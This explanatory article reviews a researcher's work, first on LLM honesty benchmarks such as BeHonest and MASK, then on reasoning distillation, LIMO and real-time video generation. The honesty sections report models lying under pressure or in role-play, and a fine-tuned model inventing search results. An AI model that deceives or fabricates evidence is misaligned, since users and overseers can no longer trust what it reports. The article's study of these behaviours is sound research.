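In a test whose instructions didn't mention refusing, ChatGPT refused the fewest unanswerable questions and Mistral-7b the most. Some of the questions were about things that don't exist, and on two sets of these ChatGPT refused only 8.9% and 6.4%. Others were unanswerable for everyone, such as whether we are alone in the universe. A model can decline these just by recognising the type of question, which is easier than identifying the limits of its own knowledge. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between benchmarks that use the same questions for every model, among which they include BeHonest, and tests that sort the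 questions by what each model gets right. They also point out that most tests of self-knowledge cover only short factual answers.

BeHonest also combines correct answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones into a single self-knowledge rate. GPT-4o scored highest, at 50.88%. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that the scores came mostly from correct answers and that refusals added very little, so in practice the rate was close to an accuracy score.

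The lying scores come from Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and try to avoid discovery. The researchers gave each model the role of a werewolf and counted how often it pretended not to be one. Llama3-70b did so in 97.53% of responses, GPT-4o in 96.91% and Llama2-13b in only 6.79%. The rules require werewolves to hide their role, so a high score may show only that a model understood the game. Llama2-13b's low score is weak evidence of honesty, since the model tended to give itself away with phrases like "as one of werewolves".

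GPT-4o lied in 62.5% of the burglar stories on average, but the rate depended on whom the lie would help. It lied every time when the lie would steer a burglar away from a valuable object, half the time when it would help an unspecified person hide something, and never when it would help the burglar mislead the police. Llama3-8b lied in every case. The two smaller Llama 2 models sometimes wrote that they were creating a false trail but then failed to create one, which Chern and co-authors attribute to poor reasoning.

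They concede a similar difficulty for consistency. A model might change its answer deliberately because of a hint in the prompt, or because of how the underlying technology produces text, and BeHonest can't distinguish dishonesty from inability. When a model's accuracy changes by a few points because the prompt is in capitals, it seems better to call the model "unreliable" than "dishonest".

### Separating honesty from accuracy

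In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues addressed the problem by asking a model for its belief before testing whether it would contradict that belief. They group *Alignment for Honesty* with research on making models more reliable, and object that game-like tests such as BeHonest's "do not directly measure lying".

A MASK test might concern whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to claim the opposite, for example in a press statement. Another model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them. A claim made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, even if the belief was false. Evasive answers don't count as lies,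 nor do answers on topics where the model has no stable belief.

Among the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to lie more (−0.60 between computation and honesty). So a benchmark that rewards correct answers can make a larger model look more honest just because it knows more.

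The objection about assigned roles partly applies to MASK too, because many of its prompts also give the model a persona. But its authors excluded obvious fiction and favoured situations where the output could mislead a real audience. Afterwards, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

These results don't refute the assumption in *Alignment for Honesty*, which made an exception for models in special situations, but they show that the exception is large. MASK also misses some fabrications that the earlier paper's prudence score would penalize. If a model invents a different author for the same paper each time someone asks, MASK doesn't count the answers as lies because they show no stable belief.

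By October 2026, the best score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard was about 96%, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score is the share of answers that are not lies, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model lacks a belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25% to 35% of answers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) therefore uses a stricter version that counts only cases where the model's knowledge can be identified. On that version, Code World Model scored around 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

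Admitting ignorance has remained a separate problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy scores treat inventing an answer the same as declining to answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy in mid-2026 on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall, but 15th on a measure much like the prudence score. That measure tracks how often a model refuses or admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly.

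Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports factual hallucinations and MASK separately. Under pressure, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models, more often asserting claims it knew to be false when it judged them fairly harmless. On factual questions without access to sources, it answered more often than Mythos 5, giving both more correct answers and more wrong ones.

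## What does Chern do at GAIR now?

Chern is still a PhD student under Pengfei Liu but now works mainly on video. Chern's homepage listed three current interests in March 2026: video foundation models (large general-purpose models that generate video), real-time video generation, and world modelling, which usually means training a model to predict how a scene will change. The latest evidence is a Hugging Face profile from June 2026, which still lists Chern as a member of the lab's groups, whose names now begin with SII, for the Shanghai Innovation Institute. People can keep such memberships after leaving a job, but there is no sign that Chern has since changed jobs.

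Chern's homepage gives no reason for the move away from factuality and alignment. There are no known talks, interviews or posts in English in which Chern discusses the move, honesty or safety, though some may exist in Chinese.

Chern's research topics changed gradually. In 2024, Chern co-wrote BeHonest, as well as papers on Halu-J, a model that judges hallucinations, and Anole, a model that generates both text and images. The publication database csauthors.net lists four 2025 papers under Chern's name, on reasoning, research assistants, charts and images. None has honesty, factuality or hallucination in its title.

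### Copying OpenAI's reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept this reasoning hidden, and other labs raced to reproduce the results. Training data was the main obstacle, because a useful example should include mistakes and how the solver recovered from them. In GAIR's first attempt, a program searched through many possible solution steps, and the researchers turned the search, including its failed attempts, into training text.

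For the second attempt, in November, Huang, Zou and colleagues took the shortcut of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (*O1 Replication Journey*, Part 2, 2024). Chern is one of the paper's seven co-first authors. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, the team prompted the smaller o1-mini to expand the summary it gives of its hidden reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model that was already good at mathematics, first on olympiad solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, then on tens of thousands of distilled solutions.

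| Model | AIME 2024, problems solved | MATH500 | Average answer length on MATH500, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% | 1,501 |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% | 944 |
| Distilled 72B model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% | 2,235 |

According to the paper's title, the distilled model surpassed o1-preview. But on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, it did so by only one problem, and on MATH500 its answers were about 50% longer. It also solved eight fewer AIME problems than o1-mini. *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that beating o1-preview doesn't mean the distilled model beat its teacher.

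Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 10,750 distilled mathematics solutions in English and Chinese, and compared it with the original on tests outside mathematics. One was ChineseFactEval, which Chern had co-written in 2023.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of three question sets | 94.3 | 93.0 |
| SimpleQA, facts in English | 10.58 | 10.41 |
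| Chinese SimpleQA | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| ChineseFactEval, ordinary questions | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| ChineseFactEval, questions that suggest a wrong answer | 89.70 | 92.65 |

Learning to reason at length did not make the model more factual. In some answers it wrote that it was using a search engine, which it didn't have, and then made up the results. By the standard of *Alignment for Honesty*, this seems worse than a wrong guess, because the user also gets false evidence for the answer. Huang and colleagues suggested giving the model web access or tools, and cited FacTool as an example. The longer reasoning did help with misleading questions. When a prompt assumed that the Pearl River was China's second-longest, the model corrected it to the Yellow River.

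The safety results were mixed too. The score fell from 92.0 to 86.5 on one set of 200 questions, but rose from 91.0 to 92.5 on another, a difference of three questions. One question in the second set was about keeping and charging an electric bicycle in a corridor. The original model gave advice about locks, while the fine-tuned model warned about fire. Huang and colleagues concluded that careful reasoning doesn't replace safety training.

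They also called their own success a "bitter lesson". They argued that a distilled model can't truly surpass its teacher, and that labs which rely on distillation won't learn to build the underlying search and reasoning methods. They worried most about students, who might learn "what works" without learning "how it works". They also objected to labs that distil without admitting it, and proposed a 100-point index of how openly a project reports its data, methods and tests. They gave their own paper 79, the highest score among the seven projects they graded, and described it as a perfect score. They gave themselves full marks for method, although they say in a footnote that they will not fully disclose their distillation of o1 because of OpenAI's terms of use.

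### LIMO: 800 worked solutions

Three months later, GAIR asked how few examples a model needs to learn this kind of reasoning. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 800 worked solutions. Chern is the fourth of six authors.

They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and discarded those that a small model could solve within four attempts. A stronger model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, wrote solutions. A program scored the solutions for length and for how often they used words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore", which they treated as signs of checking, exploring and connecting steps. The 800 best-scoring problem-solution pairs became the training set.

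The first version, released in February 2025, used 817 examples. According to the update log of GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), it scored 44.6% on the AIME 2025 exam, which had just taken place. The scores below come from the July 2025 revision.

| Training data for the same 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |
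| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| LIMO, 800 examples | 63.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |

The abstract reports an improvement of 45.8 points across benchmarks, but this is LIMO's lead over NuminaMath, and training on NuminaMath made the model worse than it was without extra training. LIMO's 19.8-point lead over OpenThoughts is a fairer measure and still large.

Ye and colleagues think the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, so a few good examples were enough to show it how to use what it knew. This fits the results, but it implies that a model without that knowledge would presumably need far more than 800 examples. Choosing the examples also took a huge pool of problems and many attempts by other models, so the method reduced the work of fine-tuning but not of the project as a whole. LIMO is itself a case of distillation, although its main comparison leaves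 out the three models that wrote the solutions. This time the group released the training data, model and code.

### Images as steps in reasoning

Chern returned to images in May 2025 with *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2025), as the first of three equal lead authors. They trained a model to draw intermediate pictures while working towards a final one. The model builds on Anole, which represents each image as 1,024 tokens and can therefore produce pictures as it does text, one token at a time. According to a footnote, Chern did part of the work at ByteDance Seed, a research group of the company that owns TikTok.

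They trained two versions. If the prompt asks for a cat and a clock, the subgoal version draws each object separately and then both together. The self-critique version draws the whole scene, writes down what is wrong with it, and draws it again. For the training examples, language models wrote the prompts, a vision model wrote the critiques, and the image generator Flux produced the improved pictures. Besides the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, training penalised differences between the visual features of the generated and target images, to make the pictures more coherent.

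On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains what its prompt describes, the subgoal version got 57% of two-object prompts right, against 38% for Anole. It placed objects correctly in only 11% of cases, up from 4%. The self-critique version improved from 51% to 59% on two-object prompts between its first and final pictures, but it got no better at counting.

The self-critique result is better evidence for the method because it compares the same model's drawings before and after the critique. Before the critique, they scored 51%, well above Anole's 38%, which suggests that the extra training alone improved the pictures. Some of the subgoal version's lead may have the same cause. Chern and colleagues did not compare that version with a model trained on the same final pictures without the intermediate ones.

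### Video fast enough for conversation

LiveTalk, from December 2025, is an animated character that a user can talk to. Chern is the first of four equal lead authors. Most video generators are too slow for conversation because they use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. They also process all frames at once, so users can't start watching until the whole clip is ready. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 took one to two minutes to produce a clip of five to ten seconds.

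Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LiveTalk*, distilled a slow model called OmniAvatar, which animates a portrait to match a recording of speech, into one that produces video in short blocks. Each block takes four steps instead of 48. The first stage of training teaches the student to jump from a partly noisy video to the teacher's finished one. The student sees only the teacher's video at this stage, but in use it has to continue from its own imperfect frames. In the second stage it therefore trains on video it has generated itself, with two other models estimating how to remove noise from it. The teacher's estimate points towards realistic video, and the estimate of a second model, the critic, points towards the kind of video the student currently makes. The student's update follows

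teacher's estimate − critic's estimate,

which shrinks to zero as the student's videos come to resemble the teacher's.

An existing version of this method worked for text prompts but produced flickering or black frames when the researchers added images and sound. Poor video from the student corrupts the critic's training, and the critic's bad estimates then make the student worse. Chern and colleagues cleaned up the reference pictures and extended the first stage from 4,000 steps to 20,000. They also doubled the learning rates in the second stage, because quality peaked early and then declined.

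These results are from one set of test clips, using a single graphics chip. FID measures how much the frames differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), and Sync-C measures how well the lips match the sound (higher is better).

| Model | Frames per second | Wait for first frame | FID | Sync-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAvatar, 14 billion parameters | 0.20 | 412.50 s | 8.82 | 6.29 |
| OmniAvatar, 1.3 billion | 0.97 | 83.44 s | 10.85 | 3.85 |
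| Distilled model, 1.3 billion | 24.82 | 0.33 s | 13.68 | 4.50 |

The distilled model is far faster, with little loss of quality. Its FID was slightly worse than that of the slow model of the same size on all three datasets, but it had better lip movements and higher automatic ratings for image quality. The 14-billion-parameter teacher still had much better lip movements than the distilled model.

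In the full system, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni listens to the user and speaks the reply, and the distilled model animates the portrait. To stop the face from changing over several minutes, the video model keeps its first three blocks and its two most recent in memory. LiveTalk responded in 1.16 seconds on average. It beat Veo 3 and Sora 2 on content and on consistency between replies, but Sora 2 scored higher for emotion, body language and naturalness. The content scores probably reflect Qwen3-Omni more than the video model, and the judge was another Qwen model. Veo 3 and Sora 2 were also at a disadvantage because they had no effective memory of earlier turns.

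Real-time video has advanced quickly since then. By July, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Vidu S1* up to 42 frames per second on consumer graphics chips, with characters that users can direct by voice.

Chern is also credited on daVinci-MagiHuman, the open model that Liu's team and Sand.ai released in March 2026. It generates picture and sound together, whereas LiveTalk needs a separate model for the voice. According to *Speed by Simplicity* (2026), most open models of this kind process video and sound in separate streams and add special connections between them. MagiHuman processes text, video and sound in one network of 15 billion parameters. Only the first four and last four of its 40 layers have some parameters specific to each type of data. This simpler design makes the model easier to speed up, and distillation cuts generation to eight steps. Generating a five-second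 clip on one H100 chip takes 2 seconds at 256p and 38.4 seconds at 1080p.

Ten people made 2,000 comparisons between MagiHuman's clips and those of two other open models. They preferred MagiHuman to Ovi 1.1 in 80.0% of comparisons and preferred Ovi 1.1 in 11.8%. Against LTX 2.3, they preferred MagiHuman in 60.9% and LTX 2.3 in 21.9%. The rest were ties. MagiHuman's speech was also easier to understand, with 14.60% of words wrong in automatic transcripts, compared with 19.23% for LTX 2.3. However, Ovi 1.1 and LTX 2.3 were the leading open models of early 2026. By October, *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) reported that its model, which uses two connected streams, had better speech results than the newer LTX 2.5, so a single stream isn't the only design that works well.

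Chern comes first among MagiHuman's 43 authors only because the list is alphabetical by given name. *Speed by Simplicity* identifies Liu and Sand.ai's Yue Cao as project leaders and doesn't describe what anyone else did.
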